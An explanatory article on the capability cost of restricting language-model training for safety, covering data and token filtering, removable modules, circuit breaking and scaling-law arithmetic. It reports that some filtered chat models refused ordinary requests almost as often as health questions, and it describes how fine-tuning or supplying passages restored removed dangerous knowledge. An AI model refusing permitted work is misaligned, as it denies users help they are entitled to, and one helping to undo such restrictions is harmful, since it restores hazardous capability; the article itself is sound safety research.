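# What It Costs in Capability to Train AI Under Safety Restrictions from the Start

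## What it means to restrict training from the start

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes want a model to lack a particular ability or never pick up a particular habit. They can restrict training from the first step, for instance by withholding some of the text, or train without limits and restrict the finished model. Either way, the model may end up less useful. This loss is the restriction's capability cost, which some writers call an alignment tax or safety tax. Researchers measure it by comparing the restricted model with a matched baseline, an unrestricted model of the same size trained on the same amount of text by the same method.

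### How a language model is made

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, usually billions of them, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the true next token probability p, its loss is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p approaches 0. The training software computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats the process on more text. The network learns biology without being taught it as a subject, because biology helps to predict text written by biologists.

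Midtraining comes next and uses higher-quality or more specialised text, such as mathematics, code, and worked questions and answers. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, normally shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Post-training is everything after midtraining. The developer fine-tunes the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and often finishes with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked.

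The stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in post-training. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion. Midtraining made up about 29% of the tokens used before post-training for SmolLM3 and about 2.5% for Olmo 3. Post-training was less than 1% of the total for both.

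Time and money follow the same pattern, though less steeply. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reported about 56 days of work on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors for a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining and midtraining, together with a short stage for handling long documents, took 47 of those days. Post-training took nine, which included running the first fine-tuning stage at four different settings to see which worked best. A developer who gets a restriction wrong at the first step of pretraining may therefore have to repeat most of the project, rather than only days of post-training.

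### Where a restriction can enter

A safety restriction can apply to the training data, the objective, or the network and its update procedure. Any of these restrictions can begin at the first training step or later.

Restrictions on data change what text the model trains on. The simplest is data filtering, which removes documents on a chosen subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A developer can also rewrite text instead of removing it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained on harmful passages that another model had rephrased to keep the facts and explain the danger. Such rewriting targets the model's behaviour and leaves most of its knowledge in place, whereas filtering targets the knowledge itself. In post-training,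 restricting data mostly means choosing example answers, such as refusals of dangerous requests.

Restrictions on the objective change what training rewards. Ordinary pretraining rewards accurate prediction of all the training text. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about a billion weights with an added signal that discouraged them from learning it. The paper also discusses whether such a signal can replace filtering. If the medical text stays in the ordinary training data, one signal rewards learning medicine while another punishes it, and a larger network might have enough capacity to satisfy both and keep the knowledge. Filtering removes most of that conflict. After pretraining, the usual restriction on the objective is a reward for declining certain requests.

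A less familiar option is to change the network and its update procedure. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called GRAM, which adds small groups of extra neurons to each layer, one group for each sensitive subject. When virology text comes up in training, the whole network can help to predict it, but the virology neurons do most of the learning, and the general-purpose weights are often frozen. The developer can later delete the virology neurons, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge. The model still trains on all the text under the ordinary objective, and the restriction affects only where in the network the knowledge is stored. GRAM has been tested on models of up to 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used it in any production model.

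### The biology example

Suppose a developer wants a model that can help a student with cell biology and a doctor with vaccines, but not someone trying to build a biological weapon. The developer can filter dangerous material out of the data before training, or train on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did both, with models of 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. The strict version removed every document that contained two or more of those terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of these documents to a small classifier trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and kept the ones it classed as ordinary. The filtered models then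 trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining documents, so that they saw as many tokens as the baseline. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

In the other approach, the team applied a technique called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. It trains a small add-on to keep the network's internal activity on harmless text the same and to push its activity on dangerous text in a direction unrelated to the original one, which scrambles the processing.

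The filtered models and the models with circuit breaking were about equally unable to answer test questions asked in the ordinary way. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text that wasn't meant to teach biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still didn't know the answers. But when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models easily used it, while circuit breaking made that harder. No model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

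Developers already make this choice. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download, as saying that the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, left large sets of viral data out of the training data.

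Each filtered training run yields one model with a fixed set of abilities, a drawback that no benchmark score captures. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that if a vetted laboratory needs the virology that the public model lacks, the developer has to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. GRAM is designed to avoid this by using four removable modules, which give sixteen configurations from one run. Refusal training and request screening are much easier to vary between customers, but they leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

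### Bootstrapping

Leaving out some virology is a mild restriction. A much stricter one would rule out training any system too capable for its overseers, and would allow more capable systems to be built only from ones that people already trust. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a scheme in 2014 and called it bootstrapping. It assumes that a weak agent, given a long time to think, can oversee a slightly smarter one. The new agent then helps to oversee one that is slightly smarter still, and so on, until the technology, rather than the overseer, limits how capable the agents can become. In Christiano's version, a person rates each action that an AI proposes, and may consult the AI itself while deciding on the rating.

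By 2016 Christiano thought the word was too broad and was calling the central step capability amplification. His example is a question-answering system that cannot determine whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and compares the two amounts. Together they have answered a question that the system could not answer alone. A developer can then train a new system to give such answers directly and use it as the starting point for the next round.

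Amplification can take a lot of computation. In Christiano's illustration, a system takes one second to act and its amplified version has a day, which is enough time for up to 86,400 calls in a row. Some abilities may also be out of reach no matter how much computation is used. If a relay of people who had never learned calculus were asked to write a textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day, it isn't obvious that any way of dividing up the work would succeed.

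A developer with no rivals could accept weaker or more expensive systems in exchange for safety. In 2017, Christiano worried about developers that do have rivals. If the trustworthy method produces weaker systems, or the same systems at much greater expense, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the most risk. Restraining that developer requires domestic regulation and international agreement, which is harder to reach when the loss of capability or added expense is greater. The biology filter raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since a rival can leave the virology in its training data.

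### Too late or too early

People tend to start with one of two intuitions, both of which Sam and colleagues describe. Safety measures introduced too late may be superficial, so that further training removes them, while measures introduced too early may damage the model's abilities before it has learned how language works.

There is good evidence for the first. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability underneath, where a little more fine-tuning can revive it. That is roughly what one would expect when post-training supplies less than a hundredth of the text. Roland and colleagues saw this happen in a model trained on everything and then put through unlearning, a procedure meant to erase a subject from a finished model. Fine-tuning on the forbidden material brought the model back almost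 to the level of one that had never been restricted. Models trained without the material recovered much less.

Restrictions imposed from the start of training don't necessarily last. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins, and even for the largest models, about $80 of computing time was enough to restore the lost performance. In *DETER*, the largest model with filtering alone matched its unfiltered counterpart on medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The extra push against medicine raised that to 2.09 million, still a hundredth of a percent of what the model had seen in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, resisted some 300 million tokens of further training. The difference may be partly due to how the studies measured performance. A model can get better at predicting medical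 text as soon as it picks up the field's vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts.

The second intuition is that early restrictions starve a model of useful knowledge, because the same knowledge can serve both harmful and harmless purposes. The virology that helps an attacker also helps someone designing a vaccine. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found that when they filtered weapons-related text too aggressively, harmless chemistry and biology suffered most. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists attack and defence in computer security as a pair that filtering may be unable to separate. More generally, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) mainly finds that, given enough computation, a language model can do best with unfiltered data. That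 paper concerns filters that remove low-quality text, not dangerous subjects, so its result applies here only by analogy. Sam and colleagues also cite some evidence that a model with no exposure to harmful material understands it poorly and complies with harmful requests more readily.

However, O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found settings at which filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. Filtering may even fail to keep the targeted knowledge from the model, because language models can sometimes infer the removed information from the remaining data.

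The two intuitions can both be true, because one is about how long a restriction lasts and the other is about how much it reduces capability. A restriction could last but reduce capability substantially, or fail quickly without reducing it at all.

### What a developer has to settle

The order of these questions matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What should the model be unable to do, and in whose hands? A company that runs the model on its own machines can screen requests and watch for abuse. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain them, and the case for restricting from the start is much stronger.
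2. Can a filter, or any other method, separate the unwanted ability from the wanted ones? If not, the developer is choosing how much useful biology to give up.
3. How much ability does the restriction cost against a matched baseline? The answer may come as test scores or as effective compute, the computation an unrestricted model would need to do equally well, and it may change with the size of the model.
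4. How much effort undoes the restriction, whether by fine-tuning or by handing the model the missing facts?
5. Does the restriction have to begin at the first step? A later start is cheaper to revise, and if it holds up equally well there is little reason to pay for an earlier one.
6. Who else is training without the restriction, and would the measured loss be enough to send users to them?

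## Measuring the capability lost

To measure how much capability a restriction removes, a developer trains a matched baseline without it and decides which subjects the restriction should affect and which it should leave alone. The developer then tests both models on both kinds of subject, repeats the process at several model sizes, and converts the gap into compute. The total also includes the cost of preparing the restricted data.

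### Setting up the comparison

Training a matched baseline means paying for pretraining twice, which is an obstacle even for small models. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of its open 1.7-billion-parameter model at about $250,000. Because of that expense, the researchers adjusted the mix of training text during a single run instead of comparing several complete runs.

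A developer who filters training data must also choose whether to train on fewer tokens or replace the removed text, and this choice can determine whether filtering raises or lowers a capability score. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the filtered models trained on extra general text in place of biology, so that every model used the same compute. They did better than the unfiltered baseline on culture, geography and history, by as much as 10% more compute would have achieved under a weak filter and 15% more under a strict one. The gain came from the extra general text. A developer who had already used up the good general text would have to repeat documents instead, and couldn't count on the same benefit.

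The next step is to define a forget domain, the subject the model should lose, and a retain domain, everything it should keep. Drawing the line between them takes judgement. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford) counts virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. It measures loss on three collections of text: medical papers for the forget domain, biology papers for the part of the retain domain most at risk, and papers from other sciences and philosophy for the rest.

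Splitting the retain domain this way helps because capability losses tend to be in subjects close to the removed material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the strict filter that improved performance on history and geography reduced effective compute on medicine, chemistry and the environment by 67%, while the weak filter reduced it by 7%. A single average over all retained subjects would have hidden most of that difference.

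The developer then measures loss and test scores in both domains. Loss on text that neither model trained on is more sensitive, because every token contributes to it and even tiny models improve smoothly. But users don't want a lower loss for its own sake, and some restrictions act on loss directly. One of Rathi and Radford's methods stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens, so a high loss on medical text is partly by design. They therefore also gave their largest models multiple-choice exams and open questions. Their smaller baselines scored too poorly on such tests to show whether filtering had any effect.

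Comparing a single pair of models measures the capability lost at only one size, and most developers will want to train larger models. Rathi and Radford trained series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which let them see whether the loss grew with size.

### Turning a gap in loss into compute

A difference of 0.01 in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers convert it into effective compute. The conversion relies on a scaling law. When developers increase a model's size and its training text together, its loss falls along a smooth curve:

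L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because no model can predict text perfectly. The other term, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose that the baseline and the restricted model both use compute C, and that the restricted model's reducible loss is r times the baseline's. Its effective compute, C′, is the amount that would give an unrestricted model the same loss:

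A·C′^(−a) = r·A·C^(−a)

Cancelling A and raising both sides to the power −1/a gives

C′ = C·r^(−1/a)

For example, if r = 1.01 and a = 0.05, then r^(−1/a) = 1.01^(−20), or about 0.82. The restricted model performs like an unrestricted one trained with 82% of the compute, so a 1% gap in reducible loss is equivalent to an 18% reduction in training compute. To catch up, the developer would need about 22% more compute, provided the restricted model improves with scale at the same rate.

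The compute penalty is so large because the exponent is small, which means each further reduction in loss takes much more compute. With a = 0.1, the same 1% gap would mean a penalty of about 9.5%. With a = 0.05 and a 5% gap, the penalty would be 62%. A small exponent also magnifies errors. If two baseline runs that differed only in their random starting weights came out 0.2% apart in reducible loss, they would seem to differ by 4% in compute, so a reported penalty of 4% could be entirely noise.

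Total loss and reducible loss are also easy to confuse. Suppose the baseline's total loss is 2.50, of which 1.50 is irreducible. A 1% increase in the reducible part raises the total to 2.51, which is only 0.4% higher. Using 1.004 instead of 1.01 in the formula, with the same exponent, gives 8% instead of 18%.

Rathi and Radford avoid estimating E by plotting total loss against compute for their unfiltered models on logarithmic axes and joining neighbouring points with straight lines. They then read off the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss. This is fairly reliable between measured points, but less so if the filtered model does worse than the smallest baseline, because they must then extend the line beyond the data.

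The percentage may change as models grow. Suppose, again for illustration, that the restricted models had an exponent of 0.049 instead of 0.05. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, r would rise from 1.01 to 1.017, and the share of compute effectively lost would rise from 18% to 29%. Rathi and Radford found a flatter curve for their filtered models on medical text, where the gap is meant to widen. The same thing could happen, more slowly, on subjects the developer wants to keep.

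### Adding the cost of preparing the data

Effective compute leaves out the work of labelling or rewriting the training text. Labelling can take little compute. Rathi and Radford's token classifier used a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Rewriting can take much more. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, partly on harmful web text that another model had rewritten. They used a 7-billion-weight model to help score documents for safety, and an 8-billion-weight model to produce more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

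By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running a model takes two. If the scoring model read 600 billion tokens, the number used in training, scoring took roughly 8.4 × 10^21 operations. Writing the new text took at least another 1.6 × 10^21. Training SafeLM took about 6.1 × 10^21, so preparing the data may well have used more computation than training the model.

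The same preparation would add proportionally much less to the training of a larger model, about 3% for one with 100 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens. The team has also published the rewritten text, so other developers can use it without repeating the work.

### Why test scores can miss a loss

Many claims that a restriction is harmless are based on test scores, which can hide a real loss, especially in small models. On a test with four options per question, a model that can reliably answer 4% of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score 28% on average. If it can reliably answer only half as many, its expected score falls to 26.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so this 1.5-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

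Whether a small model scores near chance can depend on the question format. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Ben Allal and colleagues found that SmolLM2 rose above chance only after 6 to 8 trillion tokens of training when it had to answer with a letter. Yet models of the same size that they trained on only 350 billion tokens scored between 35.5% and 37.5%, presumably in the cloze format, in which the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers. Training on the format can also help. After Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on multiple-choice questions, accuracy on similar questions rose from 23% to 66%.

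Even scores well above chance can rise slowly with more training. SmolLM2's average on knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 55.5% to 56.8% between 6 and 8 trillion training tokens. The team changed the mix of text in that period, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a restriction wasting a quarter of the compute might have lowered the average by little more than a point.

Few studies have the resources to train each model several times from different random starting weights, known as seeds. Without these repeats, researchers can't tell how much two unrestricted models would differ because of their seeds alone. Rathi and Radford give this warning about one of their own results, a very slight drop in the quality of filtered models' answers to general requests.

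Averages are also a problem because one test can decide the result. Maini and colleagues report an average of 42.8% over nine tests for a model trained on raw web text, and 42.9% for the model trained with their full set of safety data. A gain of 3.1 points on WinoGrande, in which the model works out which of two things a sentence refers to, helped keep the average up. Without that test, the average falls by 0.3 points instead of rising by 0.1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell by a third, from 7.0% to 4.7%, but this lowered the nine-test average by only a quarter of a point.

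### SafeLM against SmolLM2

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of capability in SafeLM. The study used distillation to pass SafeLM's safe behaviour on to other models. On four tests of general ability, SafeLM averaged 27.42%, while a student built on the standard SmolLM2, which has the same number of weights, averaged 48.20%. SmolLM2 with ordinary safety post-training averaged 48.00%, so distillation doesn't explain the student's higher score. Shang and colleagues call SmolLM2 the "standard-pretrained counterpart" of SafeLM, and take the gap as evidence that safety pretraining may weaken general abilities.

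SafeLM and SmolLM2 share an architecture, but SafeLM was trained on far less data. Its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, published under the team's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a budget of 600 billion tokens. So does locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the card for the version that Shang and colleagues tested. Sam and colleagues used the same budget when they reused the method. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion tokens. Training compute for models of equal size is proportional to the number of tokens, so SafeLM would have had only about 5% of SmolLM2's compute even if the safety data had not reduced its capability.

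The mix of text differed as well. For its last trillion tokens, SmolLM2's mix was 14% mathematics and included a little material adapted from GSM8K's training questions. Its average mathematics score was 3.2% after 6 trillion tokens, 7.3% after 10 trillion and 22.1% at the end. So SmolLM2 was still very poor at mathematics after 10 trillion tokens, ten times SafeLM's total, even though it had no safety restriction.

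The proper baseline is Maini and colleagues' raw-text model, since they used the same pretraining set-up for all their experiments. The table lists their scores for that model and the safety-pretrained one, then Shang and colleagues' scores for SafeLM and the student. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | Raw-text baseline | Safety-pretrained model | SafeLM, retested | Student built on SmolLM2 |
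|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 27.4 | 28.8 | 26.56 | 48.43 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 21.13 | 47.58 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.31 | 30.71 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 56.67 | 66.06 |
| Average | about 24 | 27.7 | 28.5 | 27.42 | 48.20 |

The unrestricted baseline does about as badly as SafeLM. The two teams ran their tests separately, so differences of a point between their results mean little, but a gap of almost 21 points is too large to dismiss. Nearly all of that gap would exist without any safety data, so it can't be treated as capability lost to safety training.

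In the same paper, the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues averages 42.19% on the four tests, while Zephyr-7B, a model from a different family, averages 56.94% after unlearning. This gap doesn't measure the capability lost to filtering either, because the two models are similar in size but had different pretraining.

The matched comparison suggests that SafeLM lost little capability, but the evidence isn't strong. On three of the four tests in the table, both of Maini and colleagues' models score so close to chance that a sizeable loss could go unnoticed. On their other five tests, where a loss would be easier to detect, the safety-pretrained model averages 54.4% and the baseline 54.9%. The largest drop is on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The raw-text model scored 35.2%, a model trained with rewritten text scored 33.0%, and one also trained on refusals and moral lessons scored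 33.3%. The similar drops in the last two models suggest that rewriting loses some facts, although there is only one run of each kind.

A loss of about half a point on the more informative tests is therefore a reasonable estimate at this model size and token budget. The loss might be different with 11 trillion tokens, because the model would have more ability to lose. Measuring it directly would require training a safety-pretrained model with SmolLM2's full budget and recipe, which would cost about another $250,000, plus the cost of preparing the data.

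### Checking a claim of "no degradation"

1. Look up the number of weights and training tokens for both models, on their model cards if necessary. If the token counts are far apart, the comparison says little about the restriction.
2. Find out what took the place of any text that the developer removed. Extra general text can make a filtered model look better than its baseline.
3. Check for tests on neighbouring subjects. A virology filter that leaves history scores unchanged may still have damaged cell biology.
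4. Work out what guessing would score on each test. If the baseline is barely above that, the restricted model had almost nothing to lose.
5. Read the individual scores, then recalculate the average without the test that changed most.
6. Ask how many times the researchers trained each model. With one run of each, a small difference in either direction could be luck.
7. If the study gives losses, convert the gap into compute. If it covers several sizes, see whether the percentage is rising, since a cost that is negligible in a small model may not stay so.
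8. Add the cost of labelling and rewriting, and ask whether the developer must pay it again for the next model.
9. See whether anyone checked for refusals of harmless requests, which ordinary exams rarely provoke. Maini and colleagues tested for this separately, with 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

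## Removing dangerous subject matter from the training data

Data filtering is one of the easier restrictions to study among those applied from the start of training, because several teams have trained filtered models alongside matched unfiltered ones. On broad tests, the filtered models usually score within a point or two of the unfiltered ones. The losses are larger on subjects close to the removed one, and they depend on how well the filter separates dangerous text from ordinary science.

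### How a document filter works

The simplest filters keep or discard each document whole. The main obstacle is the volume of text. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on about 410 million documents containing 500 billion tokens. Running a language model with 70 billion weights over all of them would have taken about 7 × 10^22 operations, more than twice what the team used to train a 6.9-billion-weight model. They therefore ran a check that needed very little computation on every document, and a more careful one only on those that failed it.

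The check that takes less compute is a plain text search of the training data for 6,178 blocklisted terms. The language model that proposed the terms also reviewed them and dropped those unrelated to biological risk. The team kept a term only if sensitive papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a labelled collection of biology papers. About 92% of pretraining documents passed the text search and went straight into the training set.

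A classifier does the careful check by estimating the probability that a text deals with the dangerous subjects. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Many were scientific papers, so another model rewrote some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other kinds of text. The classifier scores a long document in pieces, and the team rejects the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold.

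The threshold determines how much harmless text is removed along with the dangerous text. The team mostly used a threshold of about 1%, which removes a document even if the classifier gives it only a slight chance of being dangerous. With the threshold at 50%, which removes only documents scored as more likely dangerous than not, the two checks together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. The blocklist alone removed 8.42%, about nine times as many. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", and any two of them were enough to remove a document, so the models trained with the blocklist alone must have missed a good deal of ordinary medical text.

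Building and running both checks took 2.62 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the compute used for training. About 70% of that went to preparation, such as labelling and rewriting examples, which the team could reuse for another model. Because the filtering work depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model, the share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text.

### What document filtering did to the scores

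O'Brien and colleagues report scores for four filtered models. The models differ in whether each stage of training used the blocklist alone or with the classifier. Each question on dangerous biology has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading (PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA). All scores are percentages.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Dangerous biology | MMLU | General average | Average without LAMBADA |
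|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 58.7 |

All four filtered models score close to chance on dangerous biology, and three of them have a higher general average than the unfiltered baseline. Most of that improvement comes from LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The best filtered model scored 54.1% on it and the baseline 47.1%. It is hard to see why removing virology would help with this task. The score also seems unstable, since the same paper reports 51.9% for the unfiltered baseline in a separate experiment. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models' averages range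 from 0.8 points below the baseline to 0.2 above it.

The pattern is clearer on MMLU, where both models whose midtraining text went through the blocklist alone lost about 1.7 points, while the two whose midtraining text also went through the classifier lost 0.1 and 1.0. How the team filtered the pretraining text made no consistent difference. Filtering probably mattered more in midtraining because 30% of the tokens there came from academic text, where technical terms are common. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of midtraining documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%. The team also replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the proportion of science about the same. A developer who can afford to filter only one stage carefully should probably choose midtraining, although this evidence comes from a single run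 of each kind.

A loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is small but not trivial. O'Brien and colleagues count four of the exam's 57 topics as biology. If the whole loss were in those four, their scores would have had to fall by more than 20 points. Some of the loss may be in anatomy, clinical knowledge and medicine, which they count among the unrelated subjects.

The team also tested high-school and college biology separately, as harmless knowledge that the model should keep. They describe the effect of filtering on general abilities as minor, but they report no apparent loss only for subjects outside biology. The two biology tests together have about 450 questions, so chance alone would typically move a score by more than two points, and a real loss of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

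Circuit breaking, which the team applied to the finished baseline, had a similarly small effect on general scores, so restricting early or late made little difference on these tests.

The filtered models differed most in how long they resisted further training on the forbidden subject. They withstood up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the models restricted afterwards. The team does not think the price of computing would stop someone who had already got that far. A shortage of expert material might, since even the fairly harmless collection of papers and exam questions the team used as a stand-in cost more than $200,000 to produce. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model gave better protection across several kinds of attack than either method alone. Training on deliberately false biology did not help, and in some tests it raised the model's score on the dangerous questions.

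### Removing single tokens

Document filters work poorly on documents that mix unwanted and useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% of the training documents were more than a tenth medical by token count. A document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine, so removing them would also discard the other half, which would have been useful for training.

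A token filter needs labels for individual words in context, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered whole phrases. This process took too much computation to run on the full training set, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier and ran that instead.

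They compared two ways of using the labels. Take the sentence "The nurse changed the catheter before lunch", with "catheter" labelled as medical. Under loss masking, the model still sees the word and can use it to predict "before lunch", but its prediction of "catheter" itself doesn't count towards the training loss. Removal also excludes the word from the loss, but replaces it with a placeholder so that the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentence coherent but lets the model learn something about medical words from their context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

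Rathi and Radford measured effective compute on medical papers for every model in their series. For the largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The 30-fold slowdown is better supported than the 7,000-fold one. At the study's token counts, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so the largest model took about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 30-fold slowdown is within that range and corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million weights. Because 7,000 is beyond the range, the largest token-filtered model must have predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered one, and the exact figure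 depends on extrapolating the unfiltered models' curve below the smallest model.

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. On common health questions from the public, token filtering made answers at least ten times less likely to be correct. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. This was the intended result, since medicine was standing in for a dangerous subject, but it also shows that a filtered model offers little help to legitimate users who need the removed subject.

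The choice of filter also affected later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model then refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as it refused health questions. Exam scores would not show these refusals of ordinary requests, which might matter more to users than a point on MMLU.

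Document filtering was also less durable here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Rathi and Radford measured how much further training on medical text each of their largest models needed to return to the baseline's loss. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed the least. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, the one with loss masking 3 times as much, and the one with token removal 13 times as much. The advantage of an early restriction over a late one therefore depends a good deal on how finely the developer filters, and on whether the test is predicting medical text or answering factual questions.

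### The loss on neighbouring biology

Any filter for dangerous biology will do most of its accidental damage to a model's knowledge of harmless biology, so that is the best place to look for lost capability. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions but did not affect scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. In separate experiments on models with 521 million weights, they varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology than document filtering. But stricter token filters also made the models worse at everything else.

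*Beyond Data Filtering* suggests how the damage arises. Its weak filter removed only Wikipedia articles classed as biology, which supplied 3.7% of the tokens, but the model was still worse than the unfiltered baseline at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It had lost no articles on those three subjects, and had even trained on them slightly more, because the researchers used the remaining articles to make up the missing training steps. It must have done worse because the missing biology articles would have helped it predict text on the other subjects.

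The result comes from a model with 254 million parameters, and biology as a whole covers much more than the knowledge needed for a weapon. A narrower filter should do less damage overall, but the subjects closest to biological weapons are virology, immunology and vaccine development, where medical customers would notice even a small loss of capability.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

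*Beyond Data Filtering* is mainly about an alternative to filtering. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking, belongs to the same family as GRAM and also trains on the dangerous text. The developer sets aside a small part of the network for the forget domain, in this case one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units. Training then treats text in three ways:

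- On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- On a sample of text labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all remaining text, the whole network trains as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it. With this method, the reserved weights are already the part of the network most attuned to biology, so they absorb most of what the model learns from the article. The researchers tested this on a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they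 deleted the reserved weights, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

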